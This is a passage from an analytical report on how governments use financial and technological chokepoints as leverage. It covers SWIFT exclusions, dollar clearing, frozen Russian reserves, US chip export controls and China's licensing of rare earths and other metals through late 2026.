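American newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. It was legal in the United States, but European authorities thought it might violate their privacy laws. In June 2007 the two sides agreed that the United States would use the data only against terrorism, keep it for no more than five years and let EU officials monitor the programme. SWIFT also split its network into two zones, so that messages within the European zone would stay on servers in the Netherlands and Switzerland.

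This put the European zone's traffic out of reach of subpoenas served in Virginia, but the United States went on receiving European messages under an agreement with the EU. Cipriani and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they write that it put the traffic out of reach of American surveillance. The European Parliament voted down an interim version of the agreement in February 2010. A revised version took effect that August and required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request, so the United States now needed Europe's permission for something it had previously done alone.

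It got that permission partly because European governments wanted the results. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, and Timothy Geithner, then treasury secretary, lobbied for the programme. According to Farrell and Newman, the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of it as long as the Americans shared what they found. In 2017 the European Commission still called it an important and efficient tool. Outsiders can do little to check that judgment, because the amount and type of data American authorities have seen are not public.

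### Removing banks from SWIFT

For decades, governments imposed financial sanctions without interfering with the payment system. In 1951 the United States banned its residents from financial dealings with North Korea and froze North Korean assets under its jurisdiction, but this did not affect payments that involved no Americans. In 1986 the European Community restricted new investment in South Africa, but Britain and Germany, the two largest investors, declined to make the restrictions binding. Research cited by Cipriani and colleagues puts the cost of the financial sanctions at less than 0.25 percent of South Africa's national product a year, partly because of these gaps.

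Iran was the first country whose banks lost access to SWIFT. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions relied on it. An American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, began a public campaign against SWIFT in January 2012, and on February 2 the Senate Banking Committee approved language that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT itself. The bill was not yet law, and SWIFT said it would act once it had clear instructions from the European Union. Those came on March 15, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) extended the sanctions on Iran to financial messaging. Two days later, SWIFT cut off some 30 banks, including Iran's central bank. SWIFT's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented," according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).

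Farrell and Newman think neither side could easily have done this alone. The EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and the United States would have struggled to force a company based in Belgium to comply against united European opposition.

It is hard to say how much of the damage to Iran came from the SWIFT ban. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The ban cannot explain the whole drop, because the EU also banned imports of Iranian oil in 2012 and the United States was threatening foreign banks that handled oil payments. Iran's negotiators treated the SWIFT ban as a priority. Its removal was part of the 2015 nuclear agreement, and SWIFT reconnected Iranian banks in 2016.

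SWIFT resisted other demands when no law required it to comply. In 2004, human rights groups asked it to remove banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, and it refused because EU law did not restrict Myanmar's access. In 2014, it resisted calls to disconnect Israeli banks. That September, after Russia annexed Crimea, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution urging member states to exclude Russia from SWIFT, and SWIFT objected.

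SWIFT was less consistent with North Korea. In 2017 Belgium, acting alone, stopped SWIFT from serving certain North Korean banks that were under UN sanctions. A week later SWIFT disconnected the remaining North Korean banks, although neither Belgian nor EU law required it to. SWIFT said they no longer met its operating criteria but did not explain how.

The Iranian cut-off of 2018 went against Europe's wishes. After leaving the nuclear agreement in May, the United States gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the Iranian banks that Washington was putting back under sanctions, or face sanctions itself. The EU had stayed in the agreement, and in August it updated its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, to cover the new American measures. SWIFT still disconnected the banks in November. It said it did so for the stability of the global financial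 system, and avoided saying it was obeying Washington, which EU law might not have allowed.

Nobody knows whether the United States would have carried out its threat. Sanctions on SWIFT would have disrupted payments everywhere, including in America. A primer by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that they would probably do more harm than good. But SWIFT's managers had to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the loss of a few dozen Iranian customers, and they complied without testing the threat. The United States got what it wanted from a hub in Europe without European consent, but lost goodwill. In *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2020), Newman contrasts this campaign with the earlier one against Iran, which the United States coordinated with its allies, and warns that allies treated this way may not support it when it needs them.

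Europe and the United States acted together again after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On March 2, the EU announced that it would exclude seven Russian banks from SWIFT, in coordination with the United States, Britain and others. SWIFT disconnected them on March 12, along with three Belarusian banks. Three more Russian banks and another Belarusian one followed in June. The EU added 13 Russian banks in February 2025, bringing the number of Russian banks to 23. In July 2025, it replaced the messaging ban on those 23 banks with a ban on almost all transactions and extended the new ban to another 22 banks.

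Every member state had to agree to each of these decisions, so the first list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, both of which Europeans used to pay for Russian oil and gas. It did include VTB, the second-largest bank. The EU added Sberbank only in June, when it also agreed to phase out most imports of Russian oil.

The best evidence on the effects of these exclusions comes from TARGET2, which was then the euro area's counterpart to Fedwire. In *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024) tracked payments to and from individual bank accounts through the sanctions of 2014 and 2022. Payments with sanctioned Russian banks fell sizably, as fewer accounts dealt with these banks and those that still did exchanged less with them. Of the EU's measures, exclusion from SWIFT had the largest effect.

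The study measures the effect on the sanctioned banks, not on Russia as a whole. Hundreds of Russian banks still had access to SWIFT in March 2022, and a Russian importer whose bank had lost it could open an account at one of them. Russian trade could therefore fall by much less than the excluded banks' payments.

### Why dollar clearing reaches further

A bank can lose access to dollars while it is still connected to SWIFT, as happened to Sberbank, which held about a third of all bank assets in Russia. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Treasury gave American banks 30 days to close any correspondent accounts they held for Sberbank and told them to reject payments that involved it. Sberbank kept its SWIFT connection until June, so for more than two months it could send messages to banks worldwide but could not get an American bank to pay out dollars.

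Sberbank could not have solved the problem by going through a bank in another country. A Dubai bank that agreed to hold dollars for Sberbank would have kept its own dollars with a correspondent bank in New York, and the correspondent would have had to reject any payment it recognized as Sberbank's. The United States needed only its own banks to obey, and did not have to consult the EU, SWIFT or the United Arab Emirates.

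The weak point is that a correspondent bank may not recognize a forbidden payment. International standards normally require it to investigate the foreign banks it serves, but not those banks' customers, so it relies on the names in the payment message. A foreign bank can hide a forbidden payment by leaving a name out, as the French bank BNP Paribas did.

On June 30, 2014, BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay almost $9 billion, a record for a sanctions case and more than its profit for the previous year. According to the US Justice Department, the bank had moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system between 2004 and 2012 for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Most of the money was for Sudanese clients. Employees removed the clients' names from payment messages and routed payments through other foreign banks to hide their origin from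 correspondent banks in New York.

Much of this took place in Geneva and Paris, and France had no embargo of its own on Cuba, one of the sanctioned countries. The American case depended on the payments being in dollars. US law forbids anyone, including foreigners, to cause a violation of US sanctions. By hiding the names of sanctioned parties, BNP Paribas had caused banks in New York to handle payments that they were legally required to refuse. If the bank had made the same payments in euros and settled them in Europe, prosecutors would have lacked this link to the United States.

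The participation constraint helps explain the size of the penalty. A large international bank could bear a $9 billion penalty, severe as it was, but not the loss of access to dollars. New York's banking regulator could have revoked the bank's state licence, which would have crippled its dollar business. Instead, it suspended dollar clearing for one year in the parts of the bank most involved, chiefly those that financed trade in oil and other commodities, and required 13 employees to leave.

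Secondary sanctions penalize foreign parties for dealing with a sanctioned target, even when the transaction has no link to the United States. Under a 2010 law, the Treasury can close American correspondent accounts to a foreign bank that knowingly carries out significant transactions for certain Iranian banks, whatever the currency. The foreign bank has broken no American rule that applies to it, but it still has to choose between doing business with those Iranian banks and keeping its access to dollar clearing.

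The Treasury used this power in July 2012 against Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq. Kunlun lost its access to the American financial system but kept handling payments between China and Iran for years. The threat of losing that access would frighten almost any large international bank, but Kunlun was small, had little dollar business to protect, and had little more to lose once it was cut off. China's large banks could leave the Iranian trade to Kunlun and keep their own accounts in New York.

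In December 2023 the United States made the same kind of threat to foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024 it widened its definition of that industry to cover most sanctioned Russian companies and banks. Banks in Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates began to delay or refuse payments from Russia. Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in early 2024 than a year earlier.

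Traders had begun to adapt before that. Javorcik, Peeva and Plekhanov (2024) found that the share of Russia's imports invoiced in Chinese yuan rose by 17 percentage points during 2022. In Russia's trade with countries other than China, use of the yuan rose by an extra 4 points, on average, where the trading partner had an active currency swap line with China's central bank. The extra rise occurred only in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Data on individual transactions suggest that traders switched because they feared secondary sanctions and because the fixed cost of clearing a dollar payment was rising. A fixed cost would weigh most on small shipments, since a bank may have to do as much checking for an invoice of $20,000 as for one of $2 million.

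### When banks do more than the law requires

Large fines for sanctions violations encourage banks to be too careful. Suppose a client brings in $50,000 a year in fees, and the bank estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that serving it will lead to a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $100,000, so the bank does better to drop the client, even though the client is almost certainly harmless. A government that wants to stop one kind of transaction may therefore stop many others it never meant to forbid.

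The number of active correspondent banks fell by roughly 22 percent between 2011 and 2019, even as the value of cross-border payments grew, and the number of country pairs with a correspondent link fell by 10 percent. Cipriani and colleagues attribute the decline to low profits and the cost of complying with rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The worst losses were in small and poor countries that had done nothing to provoke them.

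The sanctions of 2022 gave banks new reasons to be cautious. Several governments listed people and companies within weeks of one another, and banks had to combine the lists quickly, often with help from outside data companies (Bandyopadhyay and Heywood, 2024). The European Commission also said it was ready to exclude more Russian banks from SWIFT at short notice. As EconoFact points out, this made the future of every other Russian bank uncertain, so foreign banks had reason to avoid even those that were still connected. In slides on the financial sanctions against Russia, Jiao, an economist at Singapore Management University, describes Western banks' departure from the Russian market as voluntary and treats it as a main channel alongside the SWIFT ban.

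The same caution can isolate a single person. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of the year the United States had put eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors on the same sanctions list as terrorists and drug traffickers. American companies may not provide listed people with money, goods or services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told the newspaper *Le Monde* in November 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking in France a few hours after he made it. He also had trouble with cards, because Visa and Mastercard are American.

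US law bound all of these companies but not a French or Dutch bank that kept a euro account for a judge. Guillou said that some banks outside the United States closed such accounts too. They risked sanctions themselves, because Trump's order also covers anyone who gives a listed official financial support or services. A judge's account earns a bank perhaps a few hundred euros a year, while the bank's access to dollars may be worth billions. Guillou urged the EU to use its blocking statute to protect the court. The SWIFT episode of 2018 suggests this would do little, since the statute was in force then and did not reduce the fear of losing access to dollars.

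Only the US president had to agree to these sanctions. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, and most of the court's member states opposed them.

### Freezing a central bank's reserves

Central banks hold much of their reserves in other countries' government bonds, usually kept with a depository abroad. In the days after the invasion of Ukraine, the G7 countries and the EU barred transactions with the Russian central bank, freezing about $300 billion, roughly half of its reserves. The United States could not have done much alone, because only about $5 billion of the frozen money was in America. Russia had moved most of its reserves out of dollars after the sanctions of 2014. About €210 billion was in the EU, most of it at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels.

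Russia still owns the assets but cannot sell them or collect the proceeds. As the bonds mature, their issuers repay Euroclear, which has to keep the cash and earns interest by reinvesting it. This income came to about €17 billion from 2022 to 2025, with a peak of €6.9 billion in 2024, based on figures from Interfax (2026). The EU takes most of the profits to support Ukraine. It received €6.6 billion from February 2024 to the end of March 2026, according to Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark*. The sanctioned Russian assets held at Euroclear continued to grow, reaching €204 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

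Until late 2025, the EU had to renew the freeze every six months, and any member state could have blocked the renewal. On December 12, 2025, the EU made the freeze indefinite over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia, using an emergency clause that needs only a qualified majority.

Using Russia's frozen assets has proved much harder than freezing them. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed to borrow the cash from Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium objected because, if a court later ordered Euroclear to repay Russia at once, it could face a bill too large for a country like Belgium to pay alone. It did not trust the other member states to share that bill. EU leaders dropped the plan that December and raised €90 billion through joint borrowing instead. Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*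 reports that Euroclear's chief executive welcomed the decision.

The dispute over using Russian assets to support Ukraine resurfaced in 2026 with little changed. On August 24, a senior EU official said that member states had no appetite to reopen it and had the same reservations as before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026). Three days later, four member states made a new appeal, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026). In their letter, the foreign ministers made a concession to Belgium's main objection, accepting that no solution could place undue financial risk on any one country (Blackburn, 2026, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*).

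Russia is fighting the freeze in court. Its central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025. A judgment there has no force in Belgium, but Russia could ask courts in other countries to enforce it against Euroclear's property. In July 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that allows Russian parties to be banned from seeking recognition of Russian judgments. The central bank has challenged the regulation before the EU's General Court as interference in its case, according to Герцен's *ЦБ оспорил в суде ЕС ограничения на признание решений российских судов*.

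On November 27, 2026, EU leaders ended 14 hours of talks without agreeing on a further loan of €45 billion for Ukraine. According to *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026), 24 of the 27 governments supported the loan, which was enough to approve it, but the budget guarantee behind it needed all 27. The failure made confiscating the Russian money more tempting but no easier. *Вести счеты* (Фенин, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that in early December the Dutch foreign ministry acknowledged no progress towards confiscation and that the Belgian government was still actively resisting it.

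## How is the supply of advanced chips used as leverage, and how did China answer?

Advanced chip production has more chokepoints than dollar payments do, and several governments control them. Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most large AI systems, owns no chip factory. Its engineers design the chips with specialized software, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Production requires every step, so a government that controls one can hold up the rest.

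### From design to finished chip

Chip designers use software to arrange billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work before it is manufactured. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of this software. All three are American businesses, though Siemens EDA has a German owner.

The factory builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below. The smallest features need extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Deep ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A factory can still make very small features with them by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and introduces errors. ASML and Nikon of Japan make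 the best deep ultraviolet machines, known as immersion machines because the light passes through water.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory on a common base and connects them.

| Step | Leading companies | Governments that can stop it | Main laws |
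|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States | US Export Administration Regulations |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | US regulations |
| Lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan, and in part the United States | Dutch order of 2023; Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act; US regulations |
| Other factory machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | US regulations; Japan's act |
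| Manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Taiwanese and South Korean Foreign Trade Acts; US regulations |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | South Korea's act; US regulations |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan, United States | Taiwan's act; US regulations |
| Gallium, germanium, rare earths | Chinese refiners | China | China's Export Control Law of 2020 |

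### Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

The United States has some power over every step except the last, although much of the work takes place in Asia. This power comes largely from the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls (rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign parties) to goods made abroad with US technology. The rule had existed in a narrow form for decades before it became a major tool in the campaign against Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment.

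In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that suppliers need a licence to serve. The requirement covered goods from the United States, and foreign goods only if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of their value. TSMC could, for example, sell Huawei a $100 phone chip with $10 of American content without a licence, and it went on making Huawei's chips for another year.

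In May 2020 the US Commerce Department changed its test for whether a chip sale to Huawei needed a licence from what the chip contained to how it was made. A sale now needed a licence if Huawei had designed the chip and the factory used certain American machines or software. This covered even chips with no American content, because every advanced factory relied on machines from companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other companies until August, when the department extended the rule to any chip made with that technology if Huawei was a party to the deal.

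TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and ended deliveries in September. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, a large share to give up, though other customers soon took up the free capacity. If TSMC had refused, it could have lost the machines, spare parts and software it needed to earn any revenue at all. Complying was therefore much better for TSMC than refusing, so the demand fell well within the participation constraint. Washington did not need the consent of Taiwan's government, much as it does not need Dubai's when it stops a dollar payment.

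Huawei sold more smartphones than any other company in the second quarter of 2020. It sold its budget brand, Honor, that November, and its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Revenue from consumer products dropped by half. The sale of Honor caused some of that drop, as did the earlier loss of Google's apps, which had hurt Huawei's phones outside China.

Huawei recovered by moving into other businesses, using up its stock of chips, and buying less advanced American phone chips under licences from Washington. It also found a new manufacturer in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made using deep ultraviolet machines and repeated exposures, in a process comparable to the one TSMC had introduced in 2018. By 2024 Huawei's revenue was back to 862 billion yuan. The cutoff had done Huawei enormous damage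 for about three years, but it had also given SMIC a large customer that badly needed SMIC to succeed.

### Extending the controls to all of China

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied the method to a whole country. It required a licence to export chips above a performance threshold to China, even from a factory outside the United States, if the factory used American technology. It also required a licence to export American machines to China's advanced chip factories. A third measure barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence, even if the equipment was foreign, so American engineers working there had to stop.

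The first threshold depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold China versions of its chips that were otherwise much the same. A year later the bureau introduced a measure that was harder to get around, total processing performance:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}.$$

Nvidia's H200, a chip from its Hopper family, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored only about 2,400, but its fast memory kept it useful for running trained AI models.

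Controls on American machines would have achieved little if Chinese factories could have bought Dutch and Japanese ones instead. The Dutch company ASML had never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, had withheld the licence since 2019. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to tighten export controls. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for the most advanced immersion machines in September. The delay gave Chinese factories time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

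The United States continued to exempt the Netherlands and Japan from its broadest claims of jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, issued in December 2024, extended the foreign direct product rule to chip-making machines made abroad, but exempted machines from countries that had their own controls, including these two. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory.

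A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would end this restraint. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), it would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip-making machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). The servicing ban could do more immediate harm than the sales ban, because lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, including those China has already bought.

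The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that Prime Minister Rob Jetten described it as "extremely unwise" in early December, and that the EU's trade commissioner also objected. ASML depends on American components, including light sources from its own subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could probably force it to comply, but doing so would hurt an ally whose cooperation Washington has relied on since 2019.

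### Which Nvidia chips may go to China

American policy on finished chips has moved back and forth. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and in July it agreed to let them resume. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, but its newer and faster Blackwell chips remained off limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. The bureau now considers applications one by one for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. That includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not Blackwell chips. The conditions in the Federal Register include these:

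- The sale must not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that no forbidden party can use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing. It charges the tariff when they enter the country because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

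The bureau approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The records mark them "Approved, not shipped", and deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

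By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which had introduced its own import approvals. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because at about $27,000 a chip, a price reported in late 2025, $2.4 billion would pay for only about 90,000 H200s.

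On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China, but she did not say why or for how long. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive a few days earlier and returned 11 days after his departure was announced. The licensing policy still allows H200 sales, but it remained unclear after his return whether Nvidia would resume them.

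Two days after Kress spoke, a new American rule took effect. It restricts chip supplies to foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The government cited the risk that chips sent to these countries would end up in China. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government also rescinded most of a worldwide licensing system dating from January 2025 but kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in force everywhere.

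Companies quickly went further than the rule required, as banks often do with sanctions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia had the manufacturers of its AI servers stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Banks reportedly suspended loans for data centres with Chinese tenants.

### China's licences for metals

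China's refiners dominate several metals that chip factories, carmakers and arms manufacturers need, so China could respond by restricting those metals even though it had no better chips to withhold. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium, and germanium comes mainly from zinc ores and coal ash. Both are useful in fast electronics and infrared equipment. Rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium help magnets keep their strength in hot motors.

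The Chinese system requires exporters to apply to the Ministry of Commerce for a licence, stating who will use the material and for what purpose. The ministry has up to 45 working days to decide. It can refuse or delay, and a foreign buyer can't easily tell deliberate delay from ordinary bureaucracy. In 2025 some foreign companies complained that officials wanted photographs of their products and details of their production. A licensing system can thus produce both effects that Farrell and Newman describe, because the government can cut buyers off and can learn from the paperwork which of them would be hurt most.

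China announced its first licence requirements, for exports of gallium and germanium, in July 2023, soon after the Dutch and Japanese governments had published their controls on chipmaking equipment. On December 3, 2024, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Some Chinese antimony still reached the United States through other countries. American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply over the following months, although neither country mines much antimony.

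The restrictions China imposed in April 2025, in response to President Trump's new tariffs, had a much greater effect. They required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them, whatever the destination. China's magnet exports in May were 74 percent lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. By early June, European suppliers of car parts had applied for several hundred licences and received about a quarter of them, according to their trade association. The restrictions therefore hurt Europe and Japan, which had not imposed the tariffs and had no comparable dispute with China.

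Washington first retaliated in May, when it told the makers of chip design software to stop serving Chinese customers and held back parts for aircraft engines. The two governments reached a deal in London in June. China promised to speed up magnet licences, and in early July the United States lifted the restrictions on design software. Less than two weeks later it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets. Nvidia had also been lobbying for it, so the magnets may not have been the only reason.

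That autumn each side claimed more authority over companies in other countries. On September 29 the United States applied its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. On October 9 China announced controls on five more rare earths and a rule closely resembling the American one, under which certain foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China would review applications connected with advanced chips individually.

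China had few means of checking what went into a component made in Germany and sold to South Korea. But it could stop supplying any company it caught breaking the rule, and a company with no other source of magnets would have been reluctant to risk that. The rule on foreign-made goods never took effect. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, and on October 30 he and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended its rule on half-owned companies for a year and halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China suspended the October controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

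China used its position in chip packaging during the same weeks. The Dutch government had used a 1952 law meant to secure supplies of essential goods to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the plant in Dongguan where Nexperia packages most of its chips. The chips are simple and often cost a few cents, but Honda had to halt production in Mexico without them. The Dutch government suspended its order over Nexperia in November.

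### The truce in December 2026

Both governments extended the truce for a short period in November 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the October controls are now suspended until January. The metals ban is suspended for longer, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The American concession on half-owned companies also continues, as Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

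| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (2024) | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users (2024) | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
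| US rule on companies half owned by listed firms (2025) | Suspended |
| US controls on advanced chips | In force, and stricter since November 19 |

China's Commerce Ministry said that the November chip rule violated the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). But it then extended the suspension of the metals ban, although it could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension expire, which required no new announcement. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said Beijing retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next step on chips went further.

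The metals gave China influence over the American tariffs and some of the newest chip controls, but the older controls remain. China still cannot buy Blackwell chips or extreme ultraviolet machines, and the United States tightened its rules again during the truce.

### What the chip controls have slowed

China has less access to the best chips than it would without export controls, but the size of the gap is uncertain because so many chips arrive by other routes. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips, about as many as the United States had approved for legal sale by May 2026.

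Part of their evidence comes from customs records. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does. This ratio proves only that servers reach China indirectly, not that they are restricted, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

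The prices are stronger evidence. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, about the price of a machine with eight high-end AI chips and far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade at about $11 billion in 2026. Their larger estimate also relies on private sources, which outsiders cannot check. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators from both parties questioning Huang at a December 3 hearing about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore.

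Renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by The Straits Times, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. Together, these two gaps in the controls would have supplied about two-fifths of the total. The November rule is meant to close the larger gap, the use of data centres abroad.

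These gaps make it risky to judge the controls by the quality of Chinese AI. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the leading Chinese models show signs of training on Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks this may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, the models were trained on chips the controls were meant to block, and their quality doesn't show what Chinese developers could do without those chips. Chinese developers have also complained about shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

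The effect of the controls on Chinese factories is easier to see. In late 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined Huawei's newest phone processor and found that SMIC's best process still packed transistors less densely than the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020. By then TSMC was starting production on a process two generations newer. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The official had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei planned a large increase for 2026.

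China is also trying to replace the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built, with help from former ASML engineers, a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The government's target was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even the later date would be sooner than many Western experts had expected.

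### Do the controls speed up substitution?

ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports the Nvidia chief's argument to Congress that a ban hands the Chinese market to companies such as Huawei, which use the revenue to improve their products and then compete with Nvidia elsewhere. In his view, Chinese developers who could buy American chips would keep writing software for them and find it hard to switch. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but it is plausible. Before 2019, Chinese phone makers had little reason to put up with SMIC's less advanced processes when they could order from TSMC.

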